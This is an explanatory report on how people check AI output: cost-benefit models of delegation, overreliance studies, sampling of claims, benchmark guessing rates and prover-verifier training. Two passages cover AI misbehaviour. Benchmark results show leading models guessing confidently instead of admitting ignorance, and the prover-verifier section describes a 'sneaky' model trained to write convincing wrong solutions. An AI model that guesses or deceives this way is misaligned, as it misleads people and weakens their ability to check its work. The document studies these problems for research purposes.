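The experiments show that people can trust a teammate whose information they cannot directly confirm. Average confidence in the supposed AI was close to 4 out of 5, although nobody else had read its information. This is further evidence against the University of Mannheim's claim that trust depends on verification, at least if people would treat a real AI the same way.

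Researchers could test whether easier checking raises trust by letting only some pilot teams keep their fact sheets. To find out whether that trust is justified, they would also have to vary whether the AI's advice is right and record who checked what. If easier checking raised trust in the AI by the same amount whether its advice was right or wrong, it would only have made the AI more persuasive.

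## What checking costs, and when people stop doing it

Checking takes time and attention, and people do less of it than designers might hope. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants rarely checked citations. Skipping a check can be sensible when an AI is usually right and its mistakes are hard to spot, though colleagues who depend on the answer may disagree.

### A model of delegating and checking

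In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task or hand it to an AI. A worker who delegates chooses how hard to check the result. If they find an error, they discard the AI's answer and do the task themselves. The worker chooses whatever gives them the highest expected payoff after subtracting their own effort.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person either accepts a recommendation or solves the problem alone. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses one point, and solving the problem alone takes effort worth half a point. Someone who always solves the problem correctly should then accept any recommendation that is at least 75% likely to be right. Huang and colleagues later added the option of checking a little or a lot.

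Their model needs these quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the AI's answer is right, and *w* is the probability that the worker gets the task right alone.
- *s* is the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1. It costs the worker *s*.
- *a* is the worker's checking skill.
- *D* is the probability that the worker notices an error when there is one.
- *b* is the worker's benefit from a correct result, *l* is their loss from a wrong one, and *c* is what doing the task costs them.

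In the version that Huang and colleagues use for illustration, the probability of noticing an error is

*D* = 1 − 1/(1 + 2 × *a* × *s*).

It rises with effort, but by less and less, since the obvious mistakes turn up first. A delegated task succeeds if the AI is right, or if the AI is wrong and the worker notices and then gets it right:

success = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *D* × *w*.

The worker's net gain from checking, compared with accepting the AI's answer unseen, is

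(1 − *q*) × [(*b* + *l*) × *w* − *c*] × *D* − *s*.

The term in square brackets is the value of catching one error. The worker has to do the task, at cost *c*, but with probability *w* doing so turns a loss of *l* into a benefit of *b*.

By default, Huang and colleagues assume that the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, with a benefit of 8 and a loss of 6. Suppose the effort of doing the task reduces the payoff by 2.5. Catching an error is then worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8, and the net gain from checking is 0.35 × 8 × *D* − *s*, or 2.8*D* − *s*. This is largest when *s* = (√(5.6*a*) − 1)/(2*a*), if *a* is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. Below that, any checking gives a net loss.

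| | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker does the task alone | none | none | 75.0% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates, skill 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80.2% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Delegates, skill 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 75.6% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Delegates, skill 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71.0% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Delegates, skill 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65.0% | 3.1 | 4.9 |

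(For the employer, a correct result is worth 14 and a wrong one costs 12, and only 30% of the worker's effort counts as a cost.)

A worker with a skill of 1 and the AI do better together than either does alone. A worker with a skill of 0.1 delegates without checking, and their success rate is ten points lower than it would be unaided, but they still prefer this because it saves them work. Any worker with a skill below about 0.47 is less accurate with the AI than without it, but better off overall. Bias and misplaced trust don't explain this, because the worker knows exactly how reliable the AI is.

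### Better AI, less checking

A more accurate AI gives the worker less reason to look for errors. A worker with a skill of 1 catches 58% of the AI's errors when it is 65% accurate, 44% when it is 80% accurate and 21% when it is 90% accurate. Above 93.75% accuracy, the worker stops checking and misses every error.

That is not a serious problem here, because 95% success is well above the 80% that the same worker achieved by checking a weaker AI. It matters more when a mistake harms other people much more than it harms the person who could have caught it.

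Making the AI more accurate can make results worse. For example, a fast worker might do the task at a cost of only 1 but have a checking skill of 0.1. Working alone gives them a payoff of 3.5, while delegating to an AI that is right 65% of the time gives them 3.1. They therefore do the task themselves and succeed 75% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, the payoff from delegating rises to 3.8. The worker then delegates without checking, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

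Huang and colleagues treat checking skill as a property of the worker, which training might improve. A natural interpretation is that better design also raises *a* or lowers the cost of *s*, because a link to the exact passage should let the same person catch more errors with the same effort. If design halved the cost of each unit of effort, a worker with a skill of 1 would keep checking until the AI was right about 97% of the time. The skill level below which nobody checks would fall from 0.18 to 0.09, but people just above it would still check very little.

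The model leaves out false alarms, in which a worker rejects a correct answer. Some people in Irons and colleagues' study did this. The model also assumes that workers know how accurate the AI is. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much in more situations.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The percentages they give imply that the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI. The AI alone matched them in 14. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time on each case, and the model implies that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of two cases is too small to prove anything, and Huang and colleagues offer the exercise as an illustration, but losing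 a little accuracy to save a lot of time is the kind of trade-off the model describes.

### Mazes, and whether people weigh the cost

Fok and Weld used a maze to explain what makes an answer verifiable. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had already used mazes to test whether people check more when checking takes less effort. Across five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time.

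In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit. The others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50).

The drawn route reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes. In the easy ones, people could find the exit about as quickly as they could follow the line, so it saved them little time. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the route to help in the medium mazes too, but it made no clear difference there. Among people who saw only the suggested exit, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones, which is consistent with people weighing the effort of checking against the ease of agreeing.

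Other experiments in the series directly varied the effort of checking and the reward for correct answers. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") is harder to follow than a drawn line because the reader has to trace each move on the maze. When Vasconcelos and colleagues offered more money for correct answers, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This matches the delegation model, in which people gain more from catching an error when the reward is larger.

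These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice and depends on how much effort checking takes. They are weaker evidence of how much a designer could reduce it in an office. Participants practised with feedback before the test, and anyone who followed the line through the maze could clearly see if it crossed a wall. A wrong claim about a job candidate is seldom so easy to recognise.

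### How people check at work

People who use AI for real tasks mostly report checks that take little effort. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) draws on 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program, nearly all in the United States. Each account described one recent task and how the researcher decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the accounts, many of which mentioned more than one kind of check.

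| How the researcher checked | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |

Running code is quick and catches any error that makes it crash, but code can run without crashing and still compute the wrong thing. Looking at the result may be enough to check a chart, but it often isn't enough for an analysis whose answer nobody knows in advance. One researcher admitted that the more complicated the code became, "the less I read it", so they checked the code least when its errors were hardest to see.

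The researchers' confidence in their own judgement of the output was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (a correlation of 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). A teammate who says they are sure an AI's answer is right may therefore be reporting their opinion of the AI, so it is worth asking what they did to check. The accounts are self-reports of a single episode, so they probably miss some checks that people didn't think to mention.

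Requiring users to approve an AI's work does not guarantee that they check it. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for reviewing research literature that stops at several stages until the user approves its work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two gave a high rating, 19 a low one and 22 a neutral one.

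About a third seemed willing to accept unchecked summaries from a system designed around human approval. They gave this opinion after a short trial, and nobody completed a full review, so it does not show what they would do in a paper published under their own names. But a user can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation, and the record would look the same whether or not they had read the summary.

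Skilled people with something at stake can do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI systems. On one type of question, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer. They made 1,440 such decisions.

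The people's first answers were right 42.6% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.2% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.4% of the time, more than the 77.5% that a team would have scored by always choosing the better of its two AI teammates, so the teams achieved complementary performance. The teams gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one 1.5% of the time, and missed 3.7% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one.

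The teams achieved part of this success with little checking. In about half the decisions, the people had no answer or were unsure of theirs, and they took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so accepting was usually reasonable. The teams also got better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed, picking the correct one 27.1% of the time early on and 87.5% by the end. Trivia players find out the right answer within moments, so learning to make these choices is much easier for them than it would be for a hiring committee.

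The players' worst lapses came from a kind of social validation. When they had a wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, they failed to adopt a correct alternative about 60% of the time. They were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Coherent reasoning and an explanation that showed an understanding of the question were better signs that an AI was right.

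On another type of question, the AI teammates could answer without asking anyone, and the people could only decide whether to silence them for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points this way than they would have by leaving the AI teammates active. The teams made 387 decisions about delegating. Of the decisions to silence an AI, only 9% came at the best moment and 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost the team points. Gor and colleagues could calculate the best moment only with hindsight, so the teams could not have known it during the game.

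### Who checks when several people could

A team has more people who could catch an error, but each of them can leave the checking to someone else. The code survey suggests that people seldom share this work. In most of the 506 accounts, the person who asked for the code also ran it and decided whether to accept it, and only 10 mentioned a review by anyone else.

Huang and colleagues model only one worker, but we can use their numbers to see why a second person might not check. Suppose two teammates each have a checking skill of 1 and care equally about the result. The first gains 0.93 from checking as carefully as is worthwhile. If the second believes the first has done this, he or she expects only 42% of the errors to remain and can gain at most about 0.14 by checking. Even the effort of opening the document could outweigh that gain. If each believes the other has checked, neither does,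 and all the errors remain.

This calculation assumes that the two people miss different errors. If both read the same fluent summary, they may well miss the same ones, which would make the second check less useful than the calculation suggests.

Having everyone check everything avoids the problem but takes a lot of effort. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that an author works out once how a scientific paper's claims and evidence fit together, while every reader who wants to check the paper has to work it out again. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of the claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper, so that readers can check one small piece at a time. Making the map is extra work for the author, but Ma argues that many readers would each save some effort.

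A team could divide an AI's answer in the same way. Five people who each spend three minutes checking the same claim use 15 minutes of the team's time. They could check five claims in that time if the AI listed the claims separately and named the person best placed to confirm each one. Everyone would also know who was responsible for each claim, so nobody could assume that a colleague had checked it. The drawback is that only one person would check each claim.

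### Prompts that force people to engage

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Such a "cognitive forcing function" might make people wait for the AI's answer, commit to their own answer first or explain why the AI could be wrong. In the best-known experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that these measures reduced overreliance. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues note, the measures also made people reject more correct recommendations, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

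The wording of the prompt seems to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault, such as a missing step. Participants judged whether the work was ready to use, answered a prompt, and then judged the work again. A comparison group clicked to proceed instead of answering a prompt.

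One prompt asked what the AI had assumed in a particular step of its plan. Another, the "what if" prompt, asked which step mattered most and what would happen if it failed or changed. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and participants did not report more mental effort. Using both prompts was not clearly better than using one, and may have been worse. People considered the "what if" prompt more helpful, so a designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the less effective prompt.

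Forced engagement does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed most markedly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most.

Every prompt also takes time, even when the AI is right. Suppose a team of three spends one minute on a prompt for each of 100 statements, five of which are wrong, and catches two errors it would otherwise have missed. That is 300 person-minutes, or two and a half hours for each error caught. Spending that long could be worthwhile when deciding who flies an airliner and excessive when choosing a meeting room. Islam and colleagues suggest making checkpoints more demanding only where an unnoticed error would do the most harm, for instance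 by requiring the user to open a cited source before approving the final report.

The delegation model offers one reason why people resent these prompts even when they work. In the example where the AI is right 95% of the time, the worker with a skill of 1 would rather not check. A prompt that forces them to spend 0.2 units of effort brings them only about 0.11 in return. Their employer gains about 0.21, because the employer has more to lose from a mistake and bears less of the effort. Paying people for checking could bring their interests closer to the employer's, and Huang and colleagues find that such a reward leads more workers to check. However, the employer has to be able to see the effort, and a click on "approve" is poor evidence that someone checked.

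Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's could backfire in a hidden profile task. It worked well in the trivia tournaments, where a first answer reflected what the players knew, but in the pilot task it would commit members to preferences formed from misleading sheets. Prompting people to state the assumptions behind the AI's answer looks safer. If Alex had recommended Alpha and the team had first had to state the assumptions behind that recommendation, somebody might have asked whether Alex had seen all the facts.

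## When broader knowledge is harder to check

The fully informed Alex had comprehensive knowledge that its teammates could confirm, but only because the researchers had put each of its facts on a teammate's sheet. In most workplaces, broader knowledge is harder to verify. An AI that knows more is likely to hold facts that nobody else can confirm, and to make more statements than people have time to check. If it covers more subjects, it will also face more questions that it can answer only by guessing.

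### Facts that only the AI holds

At least one teammate already knew each fact that the fully informed Alex shared. The partly informed Alex had 24 facts, including eight that neither teammate had read. Those eight added to what the team knew, but they were also the ones the teammates could not confirm from memory.

This conflict is unavoidable if teammates can confirm a fact only by remembering it, because a fact that someone remembers is not new to the team. If teammates can confirm 90% of an AI's facts this way, at most 10% can be new. Confirmation by teammates therefore favours an AI that pools what they already know over one that finds new information. The accuracy results showed that pooling is useful, but an organisation may want an AI mainly to read the 2,000 pages that nobody else has time for.

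In the pilot task, the eight unconfirmable facts provided much of the evidence for Gamma, the right candidate. Two people who pooled their own sheets would find Gamma two points ahead of every rival. Adding Alex's eight facts would increase that lead to six points.

It is still reasonable for people to be more doubtful of facts they do not recognise. Zercher and colleagues note that false statements by AI are often plausible and consistent, which makes them hard to tell from true ones. Suppose the partly informed Alex had stated its 24 true facts and two it had made up. Teammates with perfect memories would recognise 16 of the 26. Two of the other ten would be false, an error rate of 20%, compared with less than 8% for the whole list.

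If the fully informed Alex had made up two facts, the same teammates would have recognised all 40 true ones and known at once that the other two were false. People's memories are imperfect, so in practice some true facts would have looked unfamiliar too. Even so, made-up facts are easier to spot when an AI only pools what its teammates already know.

A team can largely avoid this conflict by checking facts against original records. If an AI reports that a pilot failed a medical examination in 2019 and names the file, a teammate who didn't know about the failure can open the file and confirm it. This requires the AI to keep track of where each fact came from, and somebody must have permission to read the source. If a selection committee is not allowed to read medical files that the AI can access, the committee could ask an authorised person outside the team to compare the AI's statement with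 the file and report only whether they match.

Some facts do not appear in any single record. For example, an AI might find that pilots who had often changed employers were more likely to leave the airline within two years. This pattern shows only across hundreds of files. An analyst could check it by repeating the count or by seeing whether it also holds for pilots whose files the AI had not used, but either check takes more skill and time than reading a page.

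An AI might also report a remark from a meeting that nobody recorded. The team then has no record to check, but it can ask the person who made the remark or look for other things that would be true if the report were correct. When an AI states something from its training and cannot say where it learned it, the team can search for an independent source. If there is none, it is safer to treat the statement as a lead than as evidence.

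When the team cannot verify a fact by any check, it can still ask whether its decision depends on that fact. In the pilot task, the decision did not, because Gamma was ahead on the two teammates' own facts. If the decision does depend on the fact, the team can limit the harm from an AI error by making a choice it can reverse, such as a trial period.

### Forty claims at 97%

An AI that knows more can also make more claims in an answer, and each additional claim could be wrong. Suppose an answer contains 40 independent claims, each 97% likely to be right. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. For a 95% chance that the whole answer is right, each claim would have to be about 99.87% likely to be right, which allows roughly one mistake in 780 claims.

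How much a mistake matters depends on how the claims fit together. A long calculation depends on every step, so one wrong step is enough to spoil the result. A count of good and bad points is much less sensitive to mistakes. Suppose each of the pilot task's 40 facts had a 3% chance of being reversed, with a good point reported to the team as bad or a bad one as good. Gamma leads each rival by six points, and one reversed fact changes that lead by two. Erasing the lead would therefore take at least three reversals that each hurt Gamma or helped the same rival. The chance of this happening with any of the three rivals is less than 2%. The list would probably contain a mistake, but it would almost certainly still favour Gamma.

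Checking every claim becomes too slow as the number of claims grows. At three minutes each, 40 claims take two hours to check and 400 take 20 hours, yet an AI can write 400 almost as easily as 40. Ma describes the same problem for science as a whole, where checking can keep up only while the effort of checking one piece of work, multiplied by the number of pieces, stays within what the community can manage. Ma also doubts that better AI will solve this by itself, because AI that writes better lets one person produce many more papers, while somebody still has to apply any better method of checking to each paper.

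### Checking a random sample

A team can check a random sample of an AI's claims instead of all of them. If a proportion *p* of the claims are wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* checks find no mistakes, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 10% for 30 checks and 1% for 300.

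"95% confident" means that if the error rate were above this limit, a sample with no mistakes would occur less than 5% of the time. The limit applies only if all 30 claims are correct. If one is wrong, the limit rises to about 15%.

Showing that an AI is highly reliable takes a lot of checking. For a 40-claim answer to have a 95% chance of containing no mistakes, its claims must be 99.87% reliable. To show that level of reliability, a team would need to check about 2,300 claims without finding an error, which would take nearly 120 hours at three minutes each. Sampling makes most sense for an AI that a team uses repeatedly. It is less useful for a single answer, because if one of 40 claims is wrong, checking 30 at random will still miss it a quarter of the time.

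The rule can also mislead when errors cluster. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 statements about 100 candidates, ten about each, and has confused one candidate with someone with the same name. All ten statements about that candidate are wrong and the other 990 are right, so the error rate is 1%. Thirty random checks will miss all ten mistakes about 74% of the time. The team would then correctly conclude that the error rate is below 10%, but this does not help if they are about to hire that candidate.

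Checking all ten statements about just three candidates would be worse. This also takes 30 checks, and it may be quicker because the team opens only three files, but it misses the mix-up 97% of the time. Checking one statement about each of the 100 candidates would be certain to find it. Teams should therefore spread their checks across sources and subjects. When they find a mistake, they should check everything else from the same source.

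Random checks also work poorly when the decision depends on one claim. Suppose 39 statements describe a pilot's experience and temperament, and one more is that the pilot has a valid licence. Ten random checks will miss the licence claim three times out of four. The team should check the licence first, then use any remaining time to check a random sample of the rest. To find such claims, it can ask of each one whether the decision would change if it were false.

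### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

Both the arithmetic and the sampling are easier if an AI declines to answer when it does not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The models cannot search the web or use other tools. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

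Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks how much heat coal coke gives off, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. Another AI does the grading. It counts "24.8" as right, "25" as partly right and "28.0" as wrong, and it counts a reply that the model is not certain as no attempt. With *c* for the number of right answers, *p* for partly right, *i* for wrong and *a* for questions not attempted, the main measures are:

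- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- guessing rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Artificial Analysis calls the guessing rate the "hallucination rate". It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right, gave wrong answers to five and left five blank would have a rate of 50%, even though only five of its 95 answers were wrong.

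Artificial Analysis updated the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting faulty ones. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026).

| Model | Guessing rate | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
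|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 48 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 58 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | about 65 | about 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | about 66 or more | about 20 or fewer |

(The wrong answers follow from the other two columns. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 follows from its score of 48. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which puts it above Opus 5.5.)

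Two other OpenAI models had similar guessing rates: 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Shortly before the November releases, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% right and a score of 46. The score is right answers minus wrong ones, so about 22% of its answers must have been wrong. That puts its guessing rate at roughly 69%, which may be the highest rate.

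Opus 5.5 gives about seven more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about a dozen more wrong ones. Excluding partly right answers, about 93% of Carbon's definite answers are right, compared with about 79% of Opus 5.5's. A team that can easily check answers might prefer Opus 5.5, because it would keep the extra right answers and discard most of the wrong ones. If the team has to rely on answers without checking them, it would probably do better to use Carbon and look up whatever Carbon doesn't answer.

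The most accurate models in these results guess the most, partly because guessing raises accuracy. If a model guesses on 20 questions, with a 30% chance of being right on each, it gets about six right and 14 wrong. On a 100-question test, those guesses raise its accuracy by six points but lower its score by eight. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage labs to train models that attempt every question. Even the firm's own overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on this test twice the weight of not guessing (10% and 5%).

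But a model can answer more questions correctly without guessing more often. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with guessing rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower guessing rate (26%) but got only 16% right. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon had higher accuracy and a lower guessing rate than all three, on harder questions.

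A low guessing rate is not enough by itself. A model that never answered would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest guessing rate, 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

The right balance also depends on how much harm a mistake does. The score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one, so guessing raises the expected score if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the AI should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

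Buyers should also check what a published hallucination rate measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis found a rate of 50% for the same model. The gap is too large to come from anything but different measures.

AA-Omniscience is only indirect evidence about an AI team member. Its questions are deliberately hard, and a model at work can usually search for an answer. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that misjudges its own knowledge may not search when it needs to. The test also covers published facts, so a model that rarely guesses about law could still fail to notice that a candidate's second reference is missing from its files.

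### Four ways to ease the conflict

Designers can respond by limiting what the AI covers, or by keeping its broad knowledge and changing how it presents it.

| Remedy | What becomes easier | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower AI, limited to certain subjects or files | Checking, because there are fewer statements and the team can open the records behind them | Finding anything outside those limits |
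| Layered answers, with the main claims on top and the evidence beneath | Finding and checking the claims that matter most | Checking claims that have no evidence beneath them |
| Stated limits of knowledge | Noticing gaps before following a recommendation | Telling which individual statements are wrong |
| Separate marks for confirmed and unconfirmed facts | Using new facts without treating them as established | Giving true but unconfirmed facts enough weight |

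A narrower AI gives up the most. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that know less but rarely guess may suit systems that pass questions on to other tools. They also warn that a model needs some knowledge of a field to search it well, such as what its abbreviations mean. A narrow AI can still give bad advice, as the partly informed Alex did. It would be safer if it reported its facts and left the comparison to the team.

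Stating the limits of an AI's knowledge takes little effort, and software can do part of it reliably by listing the files the AI has opened. This list does not depend on the model's judgement, and a committee can compare it with the list of files that should exist. The limits of what an AI learned in training are harder to state, because the AI has to recognise them itself. The guessing rates suggest that several leading models are poor at this.

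Layered answers mainly help people handle the volume of information. The map that Ma proposes for scientific papers would show which claims and evidence support or contradict each other. A limitation could then be attached to every claim it affects, whereas a paper may mention it once and leave it out elsewhere. Dividing an argument this way takes expert judgement. If the AI does it, the AI also chooses what people see first, so a team should include the lower layers in its random checks. Training a model to give answers that are easier to check can also make it less accurate, which researchers call the legibility tax.

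Marking facts as confirmed or unconfirmed deals most directly with facts that only the AI holds. The mark should show who confirmed a fact and whether they relied on memory or the original record. People may ignore facts marked "unconfirmed", which would strengthen the bias towards shared facts seen in hidden profiles.

A team can reduce that risk by comparing the options twice, with and without the unconfirmed facts. In the pilot task, a two-person team with the partly informed Alex would find Gamma ahead in both counts, so it could decide without checking Alex's eight facts. If the counts had favoured different candidates, the team would have known that its choice depended on those facts and could have checked them before voting.

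## Training models to give answers people can check

Links, quotations and labels help people check a model's answers. Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. The best-known method, which OpenAI researchers tested in 2024, trains a strong model to write answers that a weaker model can check. Training can also make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

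### Right answers that were hard to follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first studied what happens when a model is rewarded only for getting the final answer right. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward.

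*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a model that became much more accurate with training but wrote longer solutions because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes with these as with solutions from less heavily trained models. The loss of clarity is not surprising, since the reward did not depend on whether anyone could follow the working.

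### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions to be legible, meaning clear and easy to check. They used a large model, the prover, to write solutions, and a small one, the verifier, to score how likely each solution was to be right. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Instructions told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Training went in rounds:

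1. The verifier studied right and wrong solutions to the same problems and learned to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover wrote several solutions to each problem in one of its roles, and earned a reward for each.
3. The researchers added the new solutions, including the misleading ones, to the verifier's training material for the next round, so a trick that had fooled it once was less likely to work again.

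The reward depended on whether the answer was right and on how far the verifier's score was above the average for that batch of solutions. For example:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, score 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, score 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Right or wrong, score average or below | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover was rewarded most for convincing right answers, and the sneaky prover for convincing wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put playing the assigned role ahead of being convincing, but it worked less well. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

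One sneaky solution from a late round shows how small the mistakes became. Two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution's only mistake is that it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

The game is meant to produce a helpful prover that always gives correct solutions the verifier accepts, and a verifier that no prover of the same kind can convince of a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when such a prover and verifier are possible. Real training only approximates this version, and its success depended on the verifier's size. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as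 the prover did not become harder to fool.

To see if people benefited too, the researchers had 75 people judge solutions, again with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. By the end of training, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, yet people judged its solutions about as accurately as the original's. Because no person had taken part in the training, this result suggests that a small model can stand in for a human checker, at least in school maths.

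The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

### The legibility tax

The prover from the game was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model, a tax of 20 percentage points. According to OpenAI's summary, the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness, which implies that the model was right about 40% of the time before either kind of training.

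A drop in accuracy this large can easily cancel out the benefit of easier checking. Suppose a person who solves 75% of problems alone uses the 60% model and redoes every answer they judge to be wrong. To do as well as they would by accepting every answer from the 80% model, they would have to catch two-thirds of the 60% model's errors and never reject a right answer.

Newer models show a similar tension between accuracy and helpful reasoning. Developers now train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer, but mostly reward them for the final answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, showed much smaller models parts of 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 such models and measured how often the smaller models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, though the correlation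 was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first and was also among the more accurate, so a model can be accurate and still write helpful reasoning.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that reasoning written by the model DeepSeek R1 was the most useful for training other models, but people rated it the hardest to understand and the most tiring to read.

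### A separate model to write the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues had their prover use the same written solution both to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. They suspected that this had led them to overstate how much accuracy is lost when a model is trained to write solutions that are easy to check. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a clear proof.

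Kim and Lee first train a solver model only to get answers right, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working in a form that is easier to check. They call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, even if the reasoning is different. A "sneaky" version of the translator is given the correct answer and generates an argument for a wrong one. A small verifier model is trained to tell right answers from wrong ones.

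The translator's objective, averaged over all problems, is

½ × [*r*(*v*, *k*) + *r*(*v*′, *w*)].

Here *v* is the verifier's score for the ordinary translation, and *k* is 1 if that translation keeps the solver's answer and 0 otherwise. For the sneaky translation, *v*′ is the verifier's score, and *w* is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The reward *r* is always higher when its second input is 1 than when it is 0, and in that case it rises with the verifier's score.

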